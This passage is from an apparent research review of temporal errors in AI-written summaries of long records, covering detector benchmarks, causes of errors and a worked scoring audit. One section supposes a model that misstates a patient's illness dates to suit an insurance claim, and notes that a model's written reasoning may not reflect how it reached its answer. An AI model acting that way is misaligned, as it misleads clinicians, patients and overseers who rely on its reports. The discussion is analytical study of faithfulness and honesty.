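How an auditor presents the material also affects the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.48 when the summary came before the 100,000-token passage instead of after it. Another setup divided each summary into small pieces, checked each against part of the passage, and rechecked any failure against the full text. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, this flagged 92% of faulty summaries but passed only 8% of correct ones, because one failed piece was enough to fail the whole summary. Splitting a summary into claims has the same weakness if the auditor rejects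 any summary with a failed claim. A detector that wrongly fails 2% of true claims, with independent mistakes, would then reject about 55% of correct summaries with 40 claims.

### Natural errors in short summaries

FaithBench, the benchmark by Bao and colleagues, contains only natural errors, and people labelled them. Ten models wrote its 660 summaries from 66 passages. The best of twelve detectors was GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, with a balanced accuracy of 57.65%. GPT-4o reached 56.29%, and the entailment model True-NLI reached 50.62%.

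These figures are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose passages for which five detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. When detectors disagree about a summary, some must be wrong, so the same detectors would do better on ordinary summaries.

FaithBench has no category for errors of time, and half of its passages are between 106 and 380 words long, so it can't show whether detectors miss inversions more often than wrong names. It includes passages that combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, to make models more likely to merge them. Merging two episodes of one illness is a similar mistake, although the episodes are harder to tell apart because they share a patient and a diagnosis.

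People also found these errors hard to label. Agreement between annotators could be as low as zero before they discussed their answers, even though most were experts in detecting such errors.

### Planted errors as a test of detectors

Natural errors show how a detector would perform in use, but *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes them as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to annotate. Planting errors avoids these problems, and the exact location of each error is known. But *Mycelium* (2026) points out that planted errors reflect the procedure that made them, so success in detecting them doesn't necessarily carry over to natural errors.

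The evidence is mixed on whether models trained on planted errors can handle real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports on a detector trained only on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers. On 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 genuine errors. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250, so about one flag in 14 was right. Laban and colleagues, however, cite a model that learned to correct summaries from planted errors and then did poorly on errors made by real summarizers.

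Failing a planted test is therefore more informative than passing one. A detector that can't tell a correct summary from one shuffled to reverse the order of most events is unlikely to notice when a model has put just two events in the wrong order in a ten-year history. A detector that passes may still miss errors the test didn't include. For example, the judge in Zhang and colleagues' audit of hospital notes missed nearly all the unsupported dates, and none of *LongNovel*'s eight types is designed to test for unsupported dates.

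None of these benchmarks includes planted collapse errors as a separate type, though adding them would be easy. A researcher could take a record with known episodes, write two summaries that differ only in whether they merge the episodes, and check which one the detector scores higher. The test should also include vague but faithful sentences such as "She has a history of depression". Otherwise, a detector could pass by penalizing every summary that leaves out dates.

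## Why the errors arise and what they show about faithfulness

A detector can flag "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019" without showing why a model wrote it. Different causes call for different remedies. Allowing a longer summary might help if the model read the record correctly but had no room to mention the gaps. It won't help if the model misread the record.

### Four explanations

The table gives four possible causes, with an example of each from the invented record.

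| Explanation | How it could produce an error | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The model takes a course of sertraline that fell in 2014 and 2015 for two years of treatment | The model gives the same wrong length when someone asks for it directly |
| Loss in compression | The model keeps the first and last dates of the illness and drops the gaps | Direct questions get correct answers, and longer summaries contain fewer errors |
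| Substitution of the typical | The model puts the divorce before the antidepressant because that is the more familiar story | Errors lean towards the familiar pattern and are rare in records that follow it |
| Ambiguity in the source | A 2019 note reads "depression, on and off work", and the model takes this to mean one long illness | Careful readers disagree too, and rewording the note removes the error |

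These causes can combine. A model is most likely to fall back on a familiar story where the source is vague, for example.

Most of the relevant experiments use questions or sorting tasks instead of summaries, so they provide only indirect evidence about errors in summaries. Some give the model a text, while others require it to recall dates from its training. Only experiments that supply a text can test whether the model misreads it.

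### Reading time from a supplied text

Models are much better at finding a date in a short text than at combining several dates. *TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on passages built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table shows results on about 30 questions per task, which annotators had checked. DeepSeek-R1 shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3 and is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering.

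| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a time expression in the text | 98.9 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Say when an event happened | 83.2 | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| Calculate the time between two dates | 33.8 | 23.8 | 46.4 |
| Say which of two events lasted longer | 67.9 | 71.4 | 89.3 |
| Say which of two events came first | 90.0 | 83.3 | 93.3 |
| Put several events in order | 20.0 | 10.0 | 33.3 |

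The scores are percentages, but the rows aren't strictly comparable because the last one gives credit only for a completely correct order and the others use F1. Even so, GPT-4o almost always found the dates and did badly at calculating the time between them. A model with this weakness would make span errors even if it read every date correctly. The wrong ages in the German discharge summaries look like the same problem.

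Reasoning helped more with combining dates than with finding them. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 18 points on comparing durations and by 23 on ordering several events, but scored 7 points lower on identifying when an event happened.

Finding dates also became harder in longer texts. In conversations that averaged more than 15,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score for finding time expressions fell to 61.1, and it never put several events in the right order. Speakers in these conversations often used relative phrases such as "last Saturday", so length may not be the only reason.

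Wei and colleagues' results on news are harder to interpret because GPT-4o received only three articles, chosen by a search program, which may not have contained the necessary dates. The model put three events in the right order 14% to 24% of the time, and guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

Tense causes a different kind of misreading. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 16 short stories, each in two versions. A character completes an action in one version and is in the middle of it in the other. The models then judged statements about the result.

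| Wording in the story | Statement | Expected answer | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lena ran down the stairs" | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| "Lena ran down the stairs" | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| "Lena was running down the stairs" | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |
| "Lena was running down the stairs" | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |

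The models mostly treated the unfinished action as finished. The expected answers in the last two rows are debatable, because the story continues and Lena could have reached the bottom by the end. That may be why people often rejected those answers too. But it doesn't explain why the models did so much worse than people, especially since the models rarely chose "Both" or "Can't Decide".

Accuracy on unfinished actions stayed low when de Langis and colleagues removed the rest of the story, so difficulty tracking details in a longer text doesn't fully explain the errors. The researchers attribute them to over-reliance on typical usage, since stories usually present such actions as complete. If they are right, the models both misread the text and replaced what it described with what is typical. In a medical record, the same error could turn "the clinic was taking her off sertraline" into "she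 came off sertraline". All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### When people find the order hard too

If ambiguity causes many errors, people should struggle with the same passages as models. In *Time Tells* (2025), Sun, Tong and colleagues compared how well models and three annotators with research backgrounds in machine learning could put four sentences from a Wikipedia-style biography in chronological order. Some passages kept their original dates, while others had some dates rewritten as phrases such as "eight years later".

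| | Exact order, original dates (30 passages) | Exact order, mixed dates (70 passages) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 63% | 60% |
| QwQ-32B | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 41% |
| Annotators | 56% each | 30%, 34% and 42% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and QwQ-32B, did about as well with mixed dates as with original ones, while the annotators did much worse. The reasoning models recovered many of the orders that the annotators missed, so ambiguity can't explain most of the annotators' errors. The models may have memorized some of the biographies, although Sun and colleagues rearranged the events to make this less likely. The two conditions also use different passages, which may account for some of the difference between them.

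Some of the orders seem to have been ambiguous. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, two of the four sentences are dated 1961, and nothing in them shows which should come first. A score that gives credit only for the exact order would penalize a model for putting those two in the wrong order.

That example comes from a second test, in which Sun and colleagues hid one year in each passage. GPT-4 then got the exact order in 3% of the passages with original dates and in none of those with mixed dates. Sun and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on explicit dates. But random shuffling would do about as well, since four sentences have 24 possible orders. A model that sorted the three dated sentences correctly and guessed where to put the fourth would get the exact order about a quarter of the time.

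Hiding a year could also have made phrases such as "the following year" unusable, so some passages may have lost more than one date. Some errors may have come from the models copying "1,2,3,4", the answer in the prompt's only worked example.

People didn't take the version of the test with hidden years. The models had to give an order even when the passage didn't settle one, so the test can't show whether a model would invent an order in a summary, where it could leave the order out.

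### Recalling dates and putting them in order

*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on sorting twentieth-century events from memory. The test used only events that GPT-4.1 had already dated correctly in separate queries, so any sorting mistake was unlikely to come from not knowing a date.

| Events in the list | Exact order | Pairs in the right order | Exact order, events far apart in time |
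|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 94% | 55% |
| 10 | 10% | 94% | 20% |
| 20 | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 91% | – |
| 100 | 0% | 83% | – |

The third column converts the reported Kendall's tau into a share of pairs. By this measure, GPT-4.1 ordered pairs about as accurately in lists of 20 events as in lists of five. The share of perfect lists fell because longer lists have more pairs to get wrong. On average, GPT-4.1 got 0.6 of the 10 pairs wrong in a list of five and about 12 of the 190 pairs wrong in a list of 20. For the same reason, a summary that mentions many events is likely to contain an inversion even if the model orders each pair fairly reliably.

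GPT-4.1 did somewhat better when most of the events were at least 50 years apart, perhaps because it could order them using approximate dates. But each percentage comes from only 20 lists, so an improvement from 45% to 55% is a difference of two lists.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested reasoning models on a different task, sorting US presidents. GPT-4.1 got 87% of five-name lists exactly right, 10% of 20-name lists and none of those with 30 or more names. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers, was right every time, even with 43 names, and GPT-5 did the same at medium or high reasoning effort. At minimal effort, GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4.1.

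Many books and websites list the presidents in order, so a reasoning model could write out the full list and cross off the names it doesn't need. Claude's visible reasoning followed roughly this procedure in one published example. No such list exists for the events in a patient's record, so the perfect scores may not carry over to clinical summaries.

GPT-4.1 had more trouble selecting the right presidents than sorting them. In one test it had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and then sort them, and it never found the right set in 100 attempts. Summarization also requires a model to choose events as well as order them. But the researchers had checked whether GPT-4.1 knew when presidents took office, not where they were born, so it may have lacked some of the necessary facts.

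A model's answer can also depend on whether the question specifies a time by date or by event. In *Temporal Referential Consistency*, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025) asked models which employer Jaroslav Pelikan worked for right before January 1949, and which one he worked for right before Concordia Seminary. Pelikan joined the seminary in January 1949, so the answer to both is Valparaiso University.

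Depending on the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave matching answers on 34% to 42% of question pairs in which one question used an event and the other used a date. It was right on 36% to 40% of the event questions and 25% to 36% of the date questions, which suggests that models recall what came next more easily than when it happened. But the models were given no text to read, and a model that doesn't know the answer may guess differently each time, so the result is weak evidence about how models read a record. It is still a good reason to ask about time in more than one way.

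### When a familiar pattern overrides the text

GPT-4.1 sometimes replaced the list of presidents it was given with a more familiar one. In 64 of the 200 trials it added presidents who weren't on the list, often recent ones such as Obama and Biden. The longest lists had 43 names and excluded only Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, who served non-consecutive terms. GPT-4.1 added one or both of them to 95% of these lists.

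A similar substitution happens in conversations about the past. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) measures how often models give the present-day answer when the correct historical answer is different. The first question specifies a year, and the follow-ups usually leave it out. For example, a question about who was the UK's prime minister in 2012 might be followed by one about who was the deputy prime minister "at that time".

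| Model | Present-day answers, follow-up question alone | Present-day answers, with correct earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 29% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Six open-weight models | 1% to 3% | 2% to 8% |

Giving the three proprietary models the earlier questions and their correct answers reduced these errors, but more than half remained. Atri and colleagues call drift towards the present the dominant type of error. However, ChatGPT-4 answered only 44% of all questions correctly when given this context, so most of its errors probably took some other form.

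Models also give more stereotyped answers than people when asked how long an experience felt. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, showed 14 models and 60 people pairs of short scenes that lasted equally long. In one pair, a character spends an evening either doing household tasks or watching a ceiling fan spin, and the reader says which felt longer to the character. On questions of this type, people chose the empty period 70% of the time and models 84%. Across all five illusions in the study, models chose the answer that psychological research predicts 17 percentage points more often than people did (95% interval 12 to 21).

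A model that usually gives the majority answer would produce this result. If models did the same when summarizing, their summaries would be least reliable for patients with unusual histories. But the scenes didn't specify how long each evening felt, so the models weren't contradicting a source. The study therefore shows a preference for typical answers, but it doesn't show that this preference overrides information in the text.

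Repetition in a record may also contribute to errors. *EarlyDx* (2026) describes a clinician's review of 1,000 explanations that a model wrote for emergency diagnoses. Some focused on a chronic condition that appeared repeatedly in the patient's history instead of the acute problem behind the visit. For example, the model might discuss a patient's chronic lung disease instead of their new pneumonia.

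A similar bias could produce collapse errors. A model that gives more weight to whatever appears most often would keep the woman's illness and omit the gaps in it. Compression would lose this detail, and the loss would consistently make the illness look longer.

### What the remedies suggest

A remedy that works can give a clue to the cause of the error. Adding examples to the prompt greatly reduced timing errors in the emergency one-liners, and Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of examples more systematically. They gave models the correct events from hospital notes and asked them only to tag when each event happened. The scores are macro-F1 on the 52 notes that annotators had checked.

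| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.26 | 0.004 |

Examples helped three of the models, made no difference to the strongest and ruined the output of the smallest. The examples show how to apply the labels, such as when a long-standing condition counts as "before admission", so they would also help a model that read the note correctly but misapplied the labels. The gains may therefore not come from better reading.

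Doing the calculations in advance also seems to help. In the study of dementia sensor data, most models mentioned sustained abnormalities only when they received precomputed statistics. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that models have difficulty calculating durations, although the prompts also differed.

Another remedy is to write a dated list of events first and then summarize the list. In the audit of CliniCIRCA, which works this way, the model made timing errors far less often when summarizing a corrected list than when building the list. This suggests that reading causes more errors than writing, although the audit probably missed some errors in the summaries, and the summaries were long enough that the model had little need to compress.

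Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their system with the same model summarizing the notes directly, so they can't show that the list reduced errors. The extra steps also use more tokens, an average of about 62,000 per admission for the full process.

*RadTimeline* (2026) applies a similar approach to series of radiology reports and links each finding to the report it came from, which makes checking easier. Its system was nearly as good as people at grouping related findings when given the correct findings. This result is encouraging for intermittent illnesses, where the model has to decide which mentions belong to the same episode, but it doesn't show how well the system groups findings it extracted itself.

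We can rarely identify a single cause of the errors from a fix that works. Writing a dated list first could help a model that misreads, because it has to look at each date separately. It could equally help a model that loses detail when it compresses the text, because the dates are nearby when it writes the summary.

The evidence best supports the explanation that models have trouble combining dates, a problem between misreading the source and losing information in compression. Models also substitute what is typical for what the source says, at least in tasks where they have strong memories to draw on. Ambiguity probably explains some errors, but few of these experiments let a model answer that the order was unclear. The evidence on compression is the weakest, because hardly any of the experiments required a summary.

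### Faithfulness, honesty and stated reasoning

A temporal error shows that a summary doesn't match its source. Without more evidence, it doesn't show that the model was trying to mislead or that its stated reasoning was false.

| Property | What it compares | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the summary | The summary and the source | Check each statement about time against the record |
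| Honesty | What the model asserts and what it takes to be true | Find out what the model takes to be true, and whether the error serves a purpose |
| Faithfulness of stated reasoning | The reasoning the model writes down and the process that produced its answer | Change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes |

Suppose a model writes "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019" when the record shows she was well in June 2013. If the model also answers that she was depressed in June 2013, it has probably misread the record, and the summary is an honest mistake. If it answers that she was well then, the case for dishonesty is stronger but still weak, because a model can contradict its own correct answers by mistake. GPT-4.1, for example, gave the correct year for each event and then put the events in the wrong order.

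To show that a model intended to mislead, we would need evidence that the error depends on what the model stands to gain. For example, a hospital might ask for a summary to support an insurance claim that pays more for continuous illness. If the model merged separate episodes into one for the claim but kept them separate for the patient's doctor, and could state the correct dates both times, carelessness would be a poor explanation. Even then, the model might only have taken the request as an instruction to emphasize the illness.

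A summary can be faithful to the record even when the model's explanation of how it wrote the summary is false. For example, a model might write that it compared every date in the record when it actually copied the timeline from a single discharge letter. If the letter was accurate, the summary would be correct. A model could also accurately describe the method it used and still get a date wrong.

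The study of temporal illusions gives a reason to be cautious about a model's stated reasoning. The model Qwen3-32B cited psychological research or a named theory in 39% of its written reasoning. It chose the scenario expected to feel longer 81% of the time when it did this and 82% when it didn't, so the citations seem to have made little difference to its answers. Bao and Srikumar note that such reasoning may be an explanation added afterwards. The emergency explanations in *EarlyDx* have a related limitation. The model already had the correct diagnosis when it wrote them, so they show whether it can justify an answer but not how it would reach one.

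### The missing experiment

The most direct way to separate the explanations would be to ask the same model for the dates in a record and for a summary of it, and then compare the two. No published study appears to have done this for records that cover several years. It could work as follows:

1. Several people read each record and mark which dates, gaps and orders it establishes. Where careful readers disagree, the researchers treat the source as ambiguous and score those points separately.
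2. In one conversation, the model lists every dated event in the record. In others, it answers questions such as "Was she depressed in June 2013?" and "Did she start sertraline before or after her divorce?", with the option of answering that the record doesn't say.
3. In a new conversation, the model summarizes the record without seeing its earlier answers. It does this at several lengths, such as 20, 100 and 500 words.
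4. The researchers repeat the process with altered copies of the record. In one copy, for example, the woman starts sertraline after her divorce.

The researchers would then compare each error in a summary with the model's direct answer on the same point:

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The direct answer has the same error | Misreading |
| The direct answer is right, and the error disappears in longer summaries | Loss in compression |
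| The summary puts the divorce first in both versions of the record | Substitution of the typical |
| The readers disagreed, and the model's answer changes from one run to the next | Ambiguity in the source |

Suppose the summaries contain 100 collapse errors, and in 70 of those cases the model correctly answers that the patient was well during the gap. The model could evidently read the relevant passages in those 70 records, so better reading alone would probably not prevent most of the errors.

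This wouldn't prove that the model had identified the gaps while writing the summaries. A question about June 2013 directs the model to a particular part of the record, while a request for a summary doesn't. The request for a full list of dated events provides less of a hint, so it is the fairer comparison. If the model includes the gaps in its list but omits them from the summary, the researchers could add a condition in which it writes the list before summarizing the record in the same conversation. They would also need a control condition in which it first writes an equally long text unrelated to dates. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra writing rather than the dates.

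## A worked audit of a summary's treatment of time

An experiment like this needs a way to score each summary's treatment of time against its record. The procedure below combines methods that researchers developed separately for news, clinical notes, history and audio recordings. The combination is new, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before anyone looks at a summary, annotators list every episode in the source with its dates and their uncertainty.
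2. Annotators list everything the summary states or implies about time.
3. They match each claim to the episode or episodes it describes.
4. They compare the claims with the list and calculate a score for each kind of error.
5. Two people who don't know who or what wrote the summary check each apparent error, and a third settles disagreements.

### Listing the episodes

*Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation* (Surdeanu, 2013) describes a compact way to record uncertain dates. Each event gets four dates: the earliest and latest it could have started, and the earliest and latest it could have ended. A blank means the source sets no limit. If the only evidence were a note from 5 November 2014 saying that the woman was taking sertraline, the latest start and the earliest end would both be 5 November 2014, and the other two dates would be blank.

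Surdeanu acknowledges that this format can't represent recurring events. The simplest fix is to give each episode its own row and let the rows share an event name:

| Event | Earliest start | Latest start | Earliest end | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, episode 1 | 1 March 2011 | 31 March 2011 | 1 June 2011 | 30 June 2011 |
| Depression, episode 2 | 1 September 2014 | 30 September 2014 | 1 January 2015 | 31 January 2015 |
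| Depression, episode 3 | 1 February 2019 | 28 February 2019 | 1 April 2019 | 30 April 2019 |
| Sertraline | 1 October 2014 | 31 October 2014 | 1 September 2015 | 30 September 2015 |
| Divorce | 1 January 2016 | 31 January 2016 | 1 January 2016 | 31 January 2016 |

The list also needs a note on whether each gap is a period when she was well or one the record doesn't cover. "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019" contradicts a record that shows she was well in 2013, but it is only unsupported if the record doesn't cover 2013. Annotators should set the minimum length of a gap before they start.

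It helps to mark how each date was obtained. Zhang and colleagues label a date "exact" only if the text of the event gives it, and "approximate" if the model derived it from another date or a phrase such as "two weeks later". Reviewers can then check the approximate dates first.

A single annotator's list isn't reliable enough to serve as the reference. For *SemEval-2013 Task 1*, a competition in extracting times and events from news, UzZaman, Llorens and colleagues (2013) had at least two experts annotate each text and another merge their work. The experts' agreement (F1) was 0.87 on which words were events and 0.88 on the values of time expressions.

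Agreement is likely to be lower where the text leaves dates implicit. In *AI Historian*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and models could date sentences from the *Shiji*, an ancient Chinese history that spreads the same events over several biographies. They scored each answer by how much its range of months overlapped an expert-approved range. People working without AI scored 81.3% overall, but 67.1% when they had to combine two biographies. Patient records pose a similar problem, since the start of an episode may be in one note and its end in another.

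A model could draft the list for people to correct, but the draft's accuracy depends heavily on the method. A language model that dated the *Shiji* sentences in one step scored 17.1%. Lu and colleagues' system, which splits the work into nine specialised steps and keeps the source sentence for each date, scored 86.2%.

### Listing and matching the claims

The bad summary reads: "She was depressed from 2011 to 2019. After her divorce she began sertraline, which she took for two years." It makes at least five claims about time:

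| Claim | How the summary makes it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She was depressed throughout 2011 to 2019 | Stated | Contradicted |
| She began sertraline after her divorce | Stated | Contradicted |
| She took sertraline for two years | Stated | Contradicted |
| Her depression began before she took sertraline | Implied | Supported |
| Her depression began before her divorce | Implied | Supported |

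Annotators will disagree most about the implied claims. The test for misleading wording, in which several readers see only the summary, can settle disputed claims. The audit should report its results both with and without implied claims, so that nobody has to accept the annotators' interpretation of them.

Matching is harder to automate for recurrent events than for others. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) pairs events automatically when a language model gives their wordings nearly the same representation. That works for "fever" and "high temperature", but all three of the woman's episodes could appear as "depression", and the wording wouldn't show which one a summary referred to. Finger and colleagues had a related problem with the Gospels. Their automatic matcher's estimate of the order also depended on which Gospel's version of an event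 a system had copied, so they used the matcher on only one system.

A person should therefore do the matching and be able to link one claim to several episodes. "From 2011 to 2019" links to all three. Otherwise, an annotator might link it to only the first episode and record a wrong end date, which would misclassify a collapse error as a span error.

Some clinical datasets avoid this difficulty by leaving out information needed to audit intermittent events. *PMOA-TTS* (2025), a collection of timelines from published case reports, keeps only the start of an event that lasts. An audit based only on start times would count the bad summary's account of the depression as correct.

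### Calculating the scores

The table compares the bad summary with the faithful one of the same length: "She had depressive episodes in 2011, 2014–15 and 2019. She took sertraline for a year, stopping before her divorce." The order scores use only the claims each summary states.

| Score | Formula | Bad summary | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion rate | Reversed pairs ÷ comparable pairs | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
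| Kendall's tau | (Pairs in the right order − reversed pairs) ÷ comparable pairs | −1 | 1 |
| Interval overlap, depression | Months in both the claim and the source ÷ months in either | 12 ÷ 98 = 0.12 | No exact interval claimed |
| Endpoint error, depression | Average distance of the claimed start and end from the true ones | 0 | No exact endpoints claimed |
| Duration ratio, depression | Stated duration ÷ true duration | 98 ÷ 12 = 8.2 | No duration claimed |
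| Duration ratio, sertraline | Stated duration ÷ true duration | 24 ÷ 12 = 2 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 |
| Collapse rate | Intermittent events reported as continuous ÷ intermittent events mentioned | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |

A pair of events is comparable if the summary gives their order and the source establishes what the order was. If we include the two implied claims, the bad summary has one reversed pair out of three, so its inversion rate falls to 0.33 and its tau rises from −1 to 0.33. Rates from a summary this short are very unstable, so an audit should add up the counts over many summaries.

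When there are no ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the inversion rate, so it adds no information. Its main use is for comparison with other studies. Both scores can exaggerate a single mistake. *Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering* (Lapata, 2006) gives an example in which exchanging the first and last of ten items reverses 17 of the 45 pairs and lowers tau to 0.24, although the other eight items are still in order.

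Lapata also found that readers rated texts as easier to understand when their sentence order had a higher tau, with a correlation of 0.45 over 64 texts. This supports using sentence order to measure readability, but an audit of faithfulness needs the order the summary assigns to the events.

Interval overlap (also called intersection over union) can compare several separate episodes at once. When a claim fills the whole enclosing span, the overlap equals the occupancy ratio. This makes it a good measure of how serious a collapse is, since a collapse across short gaps scores close to 1 and one across years of good health scores close to 0.

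Overlap needs careful handling when dates are vague. "From 2011 to 2019" could cover anything from 86 to 108 months, depending on the start and end months intended. The table uses 98, the reading closest to the record. The faithful summary raises a bigger problem. A program that fills in every month of 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2019 gets 48 months of depression and an overlap of 12 ÷ 48, or 0.25, even though the summary is correct. "Episodes in 2011" means only that an episode fell within that year, so the auditor should check that instead of calculating an overlap.

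Overlap also penalises omissions. A summary that gave exact dates for the first two episodes and left out the third would score 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75, even though it made no false statement. Dividing the shared months by the months the summary claims, instead of by the months in either the summary or the source, gives the share of claimed time that the source supports. That share is 1 for the incomplete summary and still 0.12 for the bad one.

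The overall overlap for many events depends on how the auditor pools them. Lu and colleagues divide the total number of shared months by the total number of months in either range, which gives long events more weight. Suppose a summary dates twenty one-month events correctly and makes the collapse error above. The pooled overlap is (12 + 20) ÷ (98 + 20), or 0.27, while the average overlap per event is 0.96. Reporting both would show that one large error accounts for the low pooled figure.

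The endpoint error of 0 for the depression shows why start and end dates can't reveal a collapse. Surdeanu's score has the same weakness. It scores each of the four dates as 1/(1 + error in years) and averages the results. If an auditor compared the claim with the enclosing span, the bad summary could get a perfect 1.

The bad summary gives no dates for sertraline, so its overlap and endpoint error are undefined. An auditor could take the date of the divorce from the record and assume that she began the drug a month later, in February 2016. Two years of treatment would then end in January 2018. The start would be 16 months late and the end 28 months late, for an average error of 22 months and a score of about 0.36 on Surdeanu's measure. These figures depend on a date that the summary doesn't give, so they belong in a separate column.

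The overlap would be 0, even if the claimed treatment were another ten years later. *TAG-Bench* (Dai, Shu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with a generalised score, which subtracts from the overlap the fraction of the enclosing span that neither interval covers. Here that fraction is 4 months out of 40, so the score is −0.1. With the claim ten years later, it would be about −0.78.

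Duration ratios need a tolerance, because "two years" is a round figure. Allowing half a year either way would accept 18 to 30 months, which still excludes the true duration of 12 months. Averaging the ratios can hide errors, because if a summary doubles one duration and halves another, the geometric mean is exactly 1. The share of durations outside the tolerance is easier to interpret.

If a summary gives the number of episodes, the auditor should check that too. Dai and colleagues checked the counts of 21 AI systems that had to find every occurrence of a sound or topic in a recording. On the 387 queries with more than one occurrence, no system gave the right number more than 13.2% of the time, and all of them tended to report too few. Some of the shortfall came from answers without readable timestamps, which counted as zero occurrences. Models that summarise notes may fail differently,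 but the same check applies to them.

### Temporal awareness scoring

A summary and an annotator can describe the same order in different ways. Suppose the annotator records these three relations:

- The second episode began before she started sertraline.
- She started sertraline before she stopped it.
- She stopped sertraline before her divorce.

According to a summary, a patient's second episode began before she started sertraline, and she started sertraline before her divorce. The statement about the divorce is true but isn't on the annotator's list, so a program that checks for exact matches would mark it wrong.

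UzZaman and Allen (2011), in *Temporal Evaluation*, solve this by first adding every relation that the listed ones imply, a step known as temporal closure. Their score, temporal awareness, has three parts:

- Precision is the share of the summary's relations that the source's relations state or imply.
- Recall is the share of the source's listed relations that the summary's relations state or imply.
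- The final score is the F1 of the two.

The source implies both of the summary's relations, so precision is 2 ÷ 2. The summary establishes only the first of the three listed relations, so recall is 1 ÷ 3 and the F1 is 0.5. The bad summary states one relation, that the divorce came before the start of sertraline. This contradicts the list, so the summary's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.

UzZaman and colleagues later changed the calculation to remove redundant relations before counting. Suppose a summary wrongly puts the divorce before the second episode, but correctly says that the episode began before the treatment and that the treatment started before it stopped. It also says that the episode began before the treatment stopped, which follows from the two correct statements. The original formula gives a precision of 3 ÷ 4, while the revised one gives 2 ÷ 3, so a summary can't raise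 its precision by adding statements that its other correct statements already imply. According to *Transformer-Based Temporal Information Extraction and Application* (2025), the scoring from that competition is the most widely adopted standard for extracting temporal information.

For an audit of faithfulness, precision is the part to use, because recall penalises omissions.

Representing each event by its start and end works better than using TimeML's relations. UzZaman and Allen could find no TimeML equivalent of Allen's "overlaps", the relation between the woman's second episode and her treatment. Even then, though, temporal awareness doesn't detect a collapse if the annotator gave the depression a single start in 2011 and a single end in 2019, so the list has to include the separate episodes from the beginning.

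### Correcting for a detector's errors

A large audit might use an AI judge or another detector to find likely errors. The share of claims it flags isn't the true error rate, because it misses some errors and flags some correct claims. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it passes. The flag rate then has two parts:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

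Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The paper treats a correct answer as the positive result, so its "sensitivity" is what this audit calls specificity.

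Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 10% of claims. The true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. For 1,000 claims, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 55 | 36 | 91 |
| Correct claims | 45 | 864 | 909 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The flag rate of 10% is close to the true error rate of 9%, but only because the false flags nearly offset the missed errors. About 45% of the flags are false. If people checked only the flagged claims, they would confirm 55 errors and report a rate of 5.5%, missing the other 36 errors. They should therefore also check a random sample of the claims the detector did not flag.

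At a true rate of 2%, about four out of five flags would be false. A flag rate below 5% would give a negative estimate, which an auditor should report as 0 with its upper limit.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-checked claims. With 100 wrong and 100 correct claims, Lee and colleagues' basic variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17% around the estimate of 9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity. They suggest running a small pilot to choose how many claims of each kind to check. Here, 160 correct and 40 wrong claims would narrow the interval slightly, to between 2% and 16%.

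Checking a random sample of claims by hand, without the detector, would give a better estimate of the error rate. If people checked 200 claims and found 18 errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5% to 13%. A detector this weak is more useful for finding examples of errors than for estimating how common they are.

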